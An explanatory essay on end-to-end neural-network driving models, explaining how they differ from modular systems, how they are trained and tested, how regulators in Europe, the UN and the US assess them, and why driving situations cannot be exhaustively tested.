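# Why end-to-end self-driving models cannot be tested exhaustively, and what explanation could add to performance guarantees

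## End-to-end driving models and how they are tested

A self-driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person. For most of the field's history, engineers built modular systems, in which a chain of separate programs found the objects around the car, predicted where they would go, planned a path, and controlled the steering and brakes. An end-to-end driving model instead uses a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights come from training on examples, and trains it to go all the way from sensor input to a planned path or to the controls. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) defines the term broadly to include any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, whatever its inputs and outputs and however many stages its training takes.

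Cars with end-to-end driving models now carry paying passengers, and nobody can test them in every situation they may meet. How the system turns camera images into actions such as braking greatly affects what a maker can promise instead, and whether explaining the network's behaviour would strengthen that promise.

### One camera frame, two systems

Take a single image of a residential street in which a ball rolls out between two parked cars.

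In a modular system, the perception module first turns the frame's pixels into a list of objects, each represented by a three-dimensional box with a type, position and speed. Localisation works out where the car is on its map. Prediction estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. The planner then scores candidate paths using penalties that engineers set for things like passing close to a pedestrian or braking harshly. It sends the path with the lowest total penalty to the controller, which converts it into a steering angle and a brake command. Real systems can have many more modules. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 Grand Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had about thirty, arranged in six layers.

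Engineers choose the format in which each module in the chain passes information to the next. Tampuu and colleagues point out that for the car to slow down properly for a ball, the perception engineers must have included "ball" among the detectable types, and the control engineers must have assigned balls a penalty that varies with the place. In a residential street a child may follow the ball, while on a motorway sharp braking may cause a worse accident than hitting it. If the ball is missing from the detector's list, later modules cannot recover it. The same handover often discards the detector's uncertainty. But when the car fails to slow down, an engineer can read the list in the log and see that the ball is missing.

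An end-to-end model receives the same frame as a grid of numbers, usually along with other camera views and a route instruction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and passes the results on. These intermediate values, called activations, have no assigned meaning. A single activation may rise whenever a ball is in view, or that information may be spread over thousands of them. The model outputs either a control action or a series of waypoints, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds, which a separate controller then follows. *AppleVLM* (2026), a paper that presents a waypoint model, notes that direct control actions remove the need to design a controller, but that earlier work got more robust driving from waypoints.

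An end-to-end network can learn to respond to a ball without engineers adding balls to a list of object types. It can also use cues that a list of bounding boxes leaves out, such as a hidden car's headlights reflecting off other objects at night. But an engineer who checks the log after a failure finds only pixels, a path, and many unlabelled numbers.

### Three end-to-end designs

The simplest and oldest design is a single network that maps pixels to a path or controls, with no human-readable steps in between. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a shallow network from the late 1980s, predicted a steering angle from camera and radar images well enough to follow lanes on public roads. NVIDIA later did the same for a commercial car with a much larger network.

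A second design keeps recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but trains them jointly. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) call this "modular end-to-end planning" in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. During training, an algorithm computes how a small change to each weight would alter the error in the final path, and in a joint design this calculation runs back through all the stages to the sensor input. The stages still produce object boxes and lane maps that a person can inspect, but they commonly also pass each other embeddings, which are long rows of learned numbers. The readable outputs are then much weaker evidence of what the planner used than they would be if all the information had to pass through them, because the object list may include a ball that is not represented in the embeddings the planner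 works from.

Vision-language-action models take images and text and produce both language and driving actions. They build on networks pretrained on very large collections of text and images, in the hope that general knowledge will help in situations the driving data don't cover. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods that add some form of reasoning between observation and action. Much of this reasoning is in words, but a correct description of the scene does not ensure a good path. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes the field as having moved from direct mapping to the jointly trained designs and then towards generative ones like these. The older designs are still in use, and a single product can combine all of them.

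### Where the requirements go

Imitation learning starts from recordings of people driving. Each pairs what the sensors registered, $o_i$, with what the driver did, $a_i$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the driving policy $\pi_\theta$, the rule that turns each situation into an action, so as to minimise the average mismatch

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big),$$

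where $\ell$ measures how far the model's action lies from the human one.

Recordings of human driving consist mostly of driving straight at a steady speed, so a model can lower its average error by copying these easy stretches more exactly while getting worse at rare, hard ones. Tampuu and colleagues cite a case in which more training data made a model generalise less well. Human drivers also stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings hold few examples of a car that has drifted towards the kerb. Once the model's own small errors have carried the car there, its training offers little guidance on how to get back, a problem known as distribution shift. To add such examples, developers shift and rotate images as if the car had drifted, or disturb the human driver's steering so that the recordings include recoveries. In a method called DAgger, the model does some of the driving and an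 expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into.

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded answer with a score. The model acts, usually in a simulator, and each action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ earns a reward $r(s_i,a_i)$. From time $t$ onwards the rewards add up to a return

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r(s_i,a_i),$$

in which the discount $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A developer might give points for progress along the route and take away a great many for a collision, and the ratio between the two numbers is then a safety decision, whether or not anybody wrote it down as one.

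In a modular system, engineers can write down a requirement such as "keep two seconds behind the car ahead" and point to the line of planner code that implements it. The nearest equivalent in an end-to-end model is many recordings in which people kept their distance, or a term in the reward. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier of evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving, and lists safe distances and traffic rules among the "natural emergent properties" of that learning. Tesla concludes that its system is incompatible with rules-based, deterministic regulation, and asks for exemptions from the UN rules on driver assistance. One exemption would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

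In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued for end-to-end models on the grounds that codifying human values is "incredibly difficult" and learning them from data is easier. One of his examples, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He has a point, since a written rule for puddles would need too many exceptions. But learning from data leaves testers without written rules to check the car against. The recordings include bad human habits as well as good ones, and nobody can work out from millions of clips what the car is supposed to do at a junction that none of them shows.

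### Supervised and driverless cars in late 2026

The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from Level 0, which has none, to Level 5, which needs no human in any traffic situation. The important distinction for judging evidence is between Level 2 and Level 4. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and must step in when needed. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system does the whole task within its stated conditions, including bringing the car to a safe stop when something fails. The level indicates who is responsible but gives little information about how capable the software is. Tesla quotes the SAE standard as calling the level an expression of "the design intention for the feature".

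Tesla offers both supervised and driverless systems. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), its Level 2 product, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The same document lists Robotaxi service without a supervising driver in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. Robotaxis have driven only 1 million miles in total without supervision, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Tesla plans to extend driverless operation to customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only within the Robotaxi fleet, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. The supervised miles are not a direct substitute for driverless ones, because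 they test the network and the driver together. In its own dossier, Tesla attributes its collision figures partly to the driver's ability to take over.

The British company Wayve (2026) describes its technology as "based on end-to-end AI". Its cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver at the wheel. The approval for this service covers up to 15 vehicles, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz has signed a production deal to put the same software into its cars within two years.

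NVIDIA supplies models for other companies to build on. Its Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model from August 2026, has 34 billion weights. NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car, where it runs alongside a conventional driving stack. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report, summarises the talk at an industry summit in Japan where the company gave these figures. At the same event, the Japanese start-up Turing showed a minivan that uses one model to turn input from seven cameras into a path and control. The Chinese supplier Momenta said that it works with 26 carmakers, collects training data from their production cars, and is moving to a "world model" that learns physical regularities from driving data. A PwC consultant said that most development had moved to hybrids, which use written rules for safety constraints and an end-to-end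 network to judge the situation. If so, testing such a car means testing the network and its rules together.

### What Waymo runs

Waymo, Google's sister company, has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, by far the most of the companies here. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two encoders. A fast one fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and embeddings. A slower vision-language model handles rare scenes that call for general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Training signals run end to end through the whole system, which also produces explicit objects and road maps. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

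Waymo contrasts this with "pure end-to-end" designs. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it argues that such networks risk failures nobody can understand, and it calls its own validation layer, which tests paths against physical limits and traffic law, "non-negotiable". Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* plays down the contrast because Tesla and Wayve describe their own systems in similar terms.

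Under the definition used here, Waymo's learned driver is a jointly trained end-to-end model with a vision-language component. The car also uses lidar, radar, detailed maps and the checking layer, so its safety record reflects the whole system. Nobody outside the company can say how the network would have performed alone.

### Domains, scenarios and loops

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, such as roads, weather and speeds. Within a domain, testers define scenarios, each consisting of a road layout, an initial state and the movements of other road users over a short period. For example, a car approaches a particular crossing at 40 km/h while a cyclist comes from the right. Companies count scenarios differently. Tesla reports over 230,000 "scenario tests" in six European cities, each an encounter with a predefined road element such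 as a crosswalk, with no safety-critical event. For roundabouts, 98.9 per cent of 6,974 tests passed and about 77 did not.

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded sensor data, and the tester compares its output with what the human driver did. The output has no effect on the data the model receives next. Such tests are inexpensive and exactly repeatable, and the scores can look excellent. For example, Tang and colleagues list a model named AutoDrive-R² whose planned positions on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, were on average 0.19 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 1.45 metres for its base model. But each prediction starts from where the human driver had put the car, so small errors cannot grow into the drift that imitation learning is prone to.

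In a closed-loop test, whether on a real road, on a test track or in a simulator, the model's actions change the situations it then meets. The same survey lists ORION, another language-based model, with a success rate of 54.62 per cent on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The two figures come from different models and measure different things, so comparing them cannot establish the size of the effect. The contrast does show why an open-loop error of a few centimetres is poor grounds for confidence. Waymo likens open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car.

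### What a guarantee has to state

A performance guarantee is a claim, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the rate of harm $\lambda$ stays below a limit $\lambda_{\max}$ in domain $D$ under assumptions $A$. A hypothetical example is a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model will cause fewer than one injury crash per million miles on dry city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, provided the sensors work and the software does not change. The confidence refers to the method behind the claim. If used repeatedly, a 95 per cent method would produce a false limit at most one time in twenty.

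A performance guarantee is hard to refute if it omits its domain, rate, confidence level or assumptions. Waymo states that its cars have had over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers where it operates. This gives a domain and a relative rate, but only for past driving. A guarantee would also need a confidence level and the assumption that next year's software, streets and weather will resemble last year's.

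The word "explanation" covers two tasks that are easily confused. Explaining a decision means identifying what produced it, such as a ball that made the car brake. Locating an error means finding where a wrong result first arose, whether in a sensor, a stage of the network, the training data or the reward. Either task can succeed without the other. A modular system's log may show that the detector missed a ball, which locates the error in perception, but not why the detector missed it. An engineer may also establish that a car braked on an empty motorway because of a shadow, and still not know whether to change the camera, the network or the training data.

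## The case for requiring performance guarantees

Europe and the United States differ in who decides whether a car that nobody can fully test or explain may drive on public roads. In Europe, a government authority decides before the manufacturer can sell the car. In the United States, the manufacturer decides, and the government can investigate afterwards. The European process takes longer, so it needs a justification.

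### Harm, consent and shared faults

A developer can release a photo app and fix the faults that users report. If developers did the same with self-driving cars, some faults would be discovered only after they had killed people, including cyclists and others who never chose to ride in the cars.

She never agreed to share the road with any particular human driver either, but governments set conditions for human drivers in advance, and a driver who hits someone risks prison as well as injury. The driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people, for example, that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat. Nobody should assume this of a network without checking, so approving a network requires more evidence than licensing a learner driver.

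A fleet also fails differently from a population of drivers. Suppose 10,000 people drive in a city, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of misreading some new kind of roadworks sign. About 100 of them will misread it, and the number will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. Now replace them with 10,000 cars that all run one model, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that this model misreads the sign. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000. For $N$ vehicles and probability $p$, the variance in the number that fail is

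$$Np(1-p)\ \text{ for independent drivers},\qquad N^2p(1-p)\ \text{ for identical cars},$$

which makes it 10,000 times larger for the fleet. (Real cars with the same weights see the sign from different angles and in different light, so the truth lies somewhere in between.) A regulator who compares only expected crashes will miss this difference.

Shared faults are also easier to fix than the separate faults of 100 bad drivers, because one software update can reach every car. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and the update may introduce a new fault to the whole fleet.

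A current US case shows how weak early evidence of a problem can be. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. But if the allegation is right, it probably applies to all of the roughly 1,000 cars.

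### What waiting costs

People also die while regulators wait for evidence. At a symposium in 2016, Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, put the previous year's US road deaths at 35,200 and asked how many more people might die while waiting for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents work by the think tank's researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves as an answer.

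In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared a policy that allows automated cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. The 10 per cent policy prevented thousands more deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

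Rough arithmetic, much simpler than RAND's model, shows where such large numbers can come from. If human drivers alone would cause $D$ deaths a year, and automated cars drive a share $s$ of all miles with a fraction $q$ fewer deaths per mile, they save $D\,s\,q$ lives a year. If $D$ is 35,000, cars that are 10 per cent safer and drive 10 per cent of the miles save 350 lives a year. Cars that are 90 per cent safer and drive 80 per cent of the miles save 25,200, so reaching that state five years sooner saves 126,000. Nearly all the benefit comes from getting the much safer cars earlier, which depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on public roads.

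Today, a delay to driverless service need not stop developers from learning, because Tesla owners have supervised their cars for billions of miles and developers can also train in simulators. But when a supervising driver takes over early, developers can't see what the car would have done next. They do learn something extra from driverless operation, though I doubt anyone knows how much.

The argument also has a more basic limit. Kalra and Groves ask how safe self-driving cars should be before they are allowed on the road, and in their model, cars admitted as 10 per cent safer than human drivers really are that much safer. In practice, someone has to establish this. If the cars were instead 20 per cent worse than human drivers and drove a tenth of all miles, they would add 700 deaths a year. Requiring good evidence of a 10 per cent advantage is therefore compatible with *The Enemy of Good*,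 and such evidence is a performance guarantee with a modest threshold. The required confidence level remains in dispute, because greater certainty takes more driving and more time.

### Safer than whom, and where

"Safer than the average human driver" is the standard people mention most often, and Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers address a version of it. This standard is lower than it may seem, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It also allows a fleet to offset bad performance in one kind of driving with good performance in another.

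In a made-up example, human drivers and an automated fleet each drive 100 million miles, 90 million in daylight and 10 million at night.

| | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Night | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 105 |

The fleet has 19 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall, so it meets the standard. But it has 50 per cent more at night, so it fails a stricter standard that requires it to be no worse than human drivers in any class of situation or for any group of road users. If the rows stood for people in cars and people on foot, the fleet would be protecting people in cars but injuring more people on foot.

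The overall result also depends on how much night driving the fleet does. Let $w$ be the share of miles at night. Per million miles, the fleet and the human drivers have equally many crashes when

$$0.5(1-w)+6w \;=\; 1(1-w)+4w,$$

which gives $w=0.2$. If the company expands its evening service until more than a fifth of the miles are at night, its cars become more dangerous than human drivers overall, without a single change to the software.

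A standard for every class has its own problem, because someone has to choose the classes. If the 100 million miles are split evenly into 1,000 kinds of situation, each gets 100,000 miles, in which human drivers would have 0.13 crashes on average. One crash in a class is then almost no evidence of how safe the model is there, and some classes will look bad by chance. The standard can work only if the list of classes is short and fixed before anyone sees the results.

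Under the third option, "no unreasonable risk", a danger is unreasonable if the developer could have avoided it at an acceptable cost. In the example, if the company parked its cars at night and left those miles to human drivers, there would be 85 crashes instead of 105. The night service is therefore hard to call reasonable, even though the total looks good. Real cases are rarely so clear, and then the standard leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it.

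European law already uses this third standard. The EU's rule on approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, calls for documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users "in the relevant scenarios", so a good average alone shouldn't be enough. The new UN rules also require the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", which excludes drunk and distracted drivers. But nobody has measured how often such a driver crashes. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle regulation, would let manufacturers explain how they define and apply this standard. They could compare the car with data on real drivers or with a description of good behaviour, and neither approach would count as better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with quite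 different levels of safety.

I would make the average only a minimum requirement and add separate requirements for a short list of protected classes, such as children on foot and night driving. That stops a company from offsetting more injuries in one of these classes with fewer elsewhere, and it is still possible to test.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is the document in which a manufacturer argues that its car is safe enough. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the car gives way to people at crossings without traffic lights. The evidence for the crossing claim could be 10,000 simulated crossings and 500 test-track runs. The manufacturer then has to explain why these crossings are a fair sample of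 real ones, and why a car that gives way in the simulator will also do so on the street.

The argument is usually the weakest part of a safety case for an end-to-end driving model. The developers have no planner code to point to, so their evidence is mostly test results, and the argument has to justify extending the claim from the crossings they tested to those they didn't. The manufacturer also writes the safety case and has a strong incentive to look for evidence in its favour, so the quality of the case depends on the people who try to find flaws in it.

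Several voluntary standards describe what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. ISO 21448 covers harm that cars cause when nothing has broken, as when a working camera and a working network together mistake a white lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for developers to reduce the number of hazardous ones, including those they haven't discovered yet. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of work to machine learning, including training data. ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025), a specification for automated driving systems, also covers the safety case.

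### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include countries far outside Europe. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the forum voted twice on the same requirements because the countries belong to two partly overlapping treaties.

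Under the 1958 treaty, whose members include the EU and Japan, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185. This regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, the rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls regulations of this second kind "non-binding templates", since each country decides whether to turn them into law.

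Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object by the end of January 2027.

UNECE's summary of the January draft, reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), gives manufacturers five main duties:

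- They submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
- They run a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures that covers everything from development to cars already on the road, and let auditors inspect it.
- They show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible.
- They monitor the cars in service and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities.
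- They equip each car to record safety-relevant data.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). No fixed list of tests decides the outcome, which is sensible for end-to-end models. A developer could train a network until it passed any published list, and the passes would then be little evidence of how it behaves in other situations.

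Requiring performance guarantees does make the assessor's work harder. Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests, and draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs would let them use simulation and choose scenarios at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. But the text they work from has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions matched no requirement.

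Crashes are rare, which makes monitoring in service harder, so the European Commission has looked at warning signs that occur more often, such as following too closely. It tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving in a collection of US driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For a crash and a stretch of normal driving picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes it useful for spotting trouble early, but the recordings come from human drivers, and an end-to-end model may crash without first following another vehicle too closely.

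The rules apply only to SAE Level 3 and above, so they do not cover driver assistance systems, including Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the end-to-end system with the most cars on the road.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the cars in advance. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems is in force, according to Inside Global Tech, so manufacturers have no official test of their driving software to pass. NHTSA can still question a certification. In September 2026 it was examining how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi (Gastelu, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*).

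The main safeguard, the defect investigation, comes after the sale. In October 2025 NHTSA opened one into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It did so because of 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes against the direction of traffic, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report reposted by Sina Auto. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, but it is unclear whether the inquiry has moved beyond its first stage, a preliminary evaluation.

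The advantage of this approach is that the evidence comes from ordinary roads and includes situations no tester would have thought of. But the software was already in 2.88 million cars when the inquiry opened. A year earlier, the agency had begun a similar inquiry into about 2.4 million of them after four crashes in poor visibility.

Crash reports about supervised cars are also hard to interpret. After one fatal crash, National Transportation Safety Board investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system, according to the headline of Campbell (2026), *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Anyone who blamed the software for that crash without checking would have been wrong.

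The US government voted for the global rules in June, but this doesn't commit it to using them. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that supports such a regulation should start adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it concludes that it can't. So far NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case, and the comment period runs until July 2027. NHTSA also wants to renew its incident-reporting requirements, with less work for companies and a focus on safety-critical information. Those reports are much of the evidence the agency has, because it doesn't approve vehicles in advance.

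### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving as a driver-assistance system, and it has since urged the rest of the EU to accept it. RDW has not told the public why it concluded that the system is safe. It says the details would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*). Tesla had made the same argument to RDW, and emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show the company pressing for confidentiality since late 2024.

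Reuters reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW defended its decision by saying that it had not relied on those figures and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads. It did not specify how it measured performance or safety.

Experts in European vehicle-safety law told Reuters that RDW cites trade secrets to withhold far too much information. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors in Brussels could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe, based on one country's approval.

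Tesla has secrets worth protecting, such as the network's design and the data behind it, but it's harder to see why the number of test miles, the pass criteria and the number of failures should be secret. Tesla's own dossier for regulators already gives results of that kind, including its pass rate at roundabouts. RDW would have a better case for withholding the exact scenarios, since a developer could train on them before the next assessment, but it could still publish its method and totals. Without these, outsiders have no failure rate or confidence level from the regulator, so they have to take the approval on trust, however well RDW tested the car.

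### Whether the rules require explanations

None of the five duties in UNECE's summary requires explaining the model. The American system, which has no federal rule for driving software, does not require it either. A manufacturer may include explanations as evidence in a safety case, but it can also rely on tests, procedures and monitoring.

Balcombe (2023) supported the idea while the rules were taking shape. His talk at a UN telecommunications symposium, *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, listed "Predictability + Explainability" beside both the authorisation of a car and its monitoring on the road. In his example, a self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone. If nobody saw it happen, investigators depend on information from the car. Under the new rules, the car will have recorded safety-relevant data, which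 should help to establish how fast it was going and when it braked. With an end-to-end model, those data may still not explain why it didn't brake sooner.

Japan raised this problem with the UN drafting group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, Japan credits end-to-end systems with flexible driving and less need for detailed maps. But it is concerned that it is hard to see how the model decides, reproduce its behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

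The Netherlands has proposed a different approach to AI in vehicles, in which authorities would regulate how a company manages its data, training, validation and changes. One stated advantage is that manufacturers would avoid AI test procedures for each product and new approvals for model updates. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier draft UN resolution on AI in vehicles, described by GlobalAutoRegs, under which an update that significantly changes a certified function should require recertification. The choice between these approaches matters greatly for end-to-end models, because retraining one can change its behavior in any situation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group plans to produce intermediate amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

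## Why driving situations cannot be listed

The new UN rules contain no fixed list of tests. Nobody knows every situation that could arise in a car's operational design domain, and a complete list would be far too long to test. An assessor therefore has to infer how the model will behave in untested situations from how it behaves in tested ones.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a tester describes a car's approach to a pedestrian crossing with 20 parameters, such as the car's speed, the distance to the crossing, the height of the sun, the amount of rain and the size of the pedestrian. Each parameter gets five values, so the speed is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 km/h. The number of cases is

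$$5^{20}=95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625\approx 9.5\times 10^{13}.$$

A simulator running 10,000 cases a second would need about 300 years to cover every combination. With ten values for each parameter, it would need more than 300 million years.

Many of these cases are pointless or impossible, and the tester can drop them. Dropping 99.9 per cent would cut the work to about 110 days. A rich company could shorten that by buying more computers, but it would have to start again each time it retrained the model. Speed is also continuous, so five values describe it only crudely, and a model that brakes in time at 40 and 50 km/h may not do so at 46. The parameters also change during the scenario. If a cyclist can do any of five things in each second, that one cyclist has nearly 10 million possible sequences of actions in ten seconds.

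### Covering pairs and triples

Software testers often deal with large counts by giving up on full combinations. They choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. With three parameters of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Weather | Light | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | No |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Yes |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Yes |
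| 4 | Rain | Night | No |

The tests include rain at night, a cyclist at night and a cyclist in the rain, but not a cyclist on a rainy night.

The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Twenty parameters with five values each have 4,750 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 of them at once, so 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. Fewer than 1,500 tests can cover all 142,500 triples, and about 316,000 can cover every set of six values. The simulator that needed 300 years to run every combination would finish those 316,000 tests in half a minute.

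Testing only combinations of up to six values assumes that no failure needs more than six particular values at once. Evidence from ordinary software supports this assumption. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in several kinds of program and found none that needed more than six conditions. In a NASA database system, 67 per cent of the failures needed only one particular value, and 98 per cent needed at most three.

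Testing every combination of a few conditions makes sense for code that people write by hand. A typical bug is in code that runs only when two or three conditions hold, so any test that meets those conditions will trigger it. A neural network instead adds up a very large number of small influences. Suppose a model detects a pedestrian when an internal score is above 0.5. The score is 0.9 in good conditions, and low sun, a wet road, a grey coat and several other things each lower it by 0.06. Any six of them leave the score at 0.54, and the model still detects the pedestrian. A seventh lowers it to 0.48, and the model misses the pedestrian. A test set that covers every combination of six is not guaranteed to include those seven together.

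Covering pairs or triples of parameter values is still worth doing, because it finds simple failures with relatively few tests. It can't find a failure that depends on something missing from the 20 parameters.

### An open context

Driving situations cannot be listed because any list of the parameters relevant to them is incomplete, and new ones keep appearing. Engineers call such an environment an open context. Chess also has far more positions than anyone could list, but its rules define exactly what a position is. A careful tester in 2015 would have had no parameter for rental scooters lying across a cycle lane, because the companies that now rent them out didn't exist. Few testers would have thought of a polished tanker lorry that reflects the road behind the car.

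After a failure, a tester can add the missing parameter. This helps with the next version of the car but does not strengthen the evidence used to approve the last one.

A company can reduce the problem by narrowing the operational design domain, for example by keeping its cars out of snow and off mountain roads. But a domain such as "dry city streets up to 50 km/h" still includes every parade, burst water main and film set on those streets, and the company can exclude only what it has thought of. The car also has to detect when it has left its domain, and it can get this wrong.

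### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

It is possible to estimate how incomplete a list is without knowing what is missing from it. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. If a log contains $n$ observations, and $n_1$ types appear in it exactly once, the estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new type is

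$$\hat p_{\text{new}}=\frac{n_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a fleet's engineers have logged 10,000 odd events and sorted them into types such as "mattress in the lane" or "loose horse", and 120 of the types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next odd event will be of a type not in the log is 120/10,000, or 1.2 per cent. If the fleet meets 1,000 odd events a day, about 12 of tomorrow's will be of new types.

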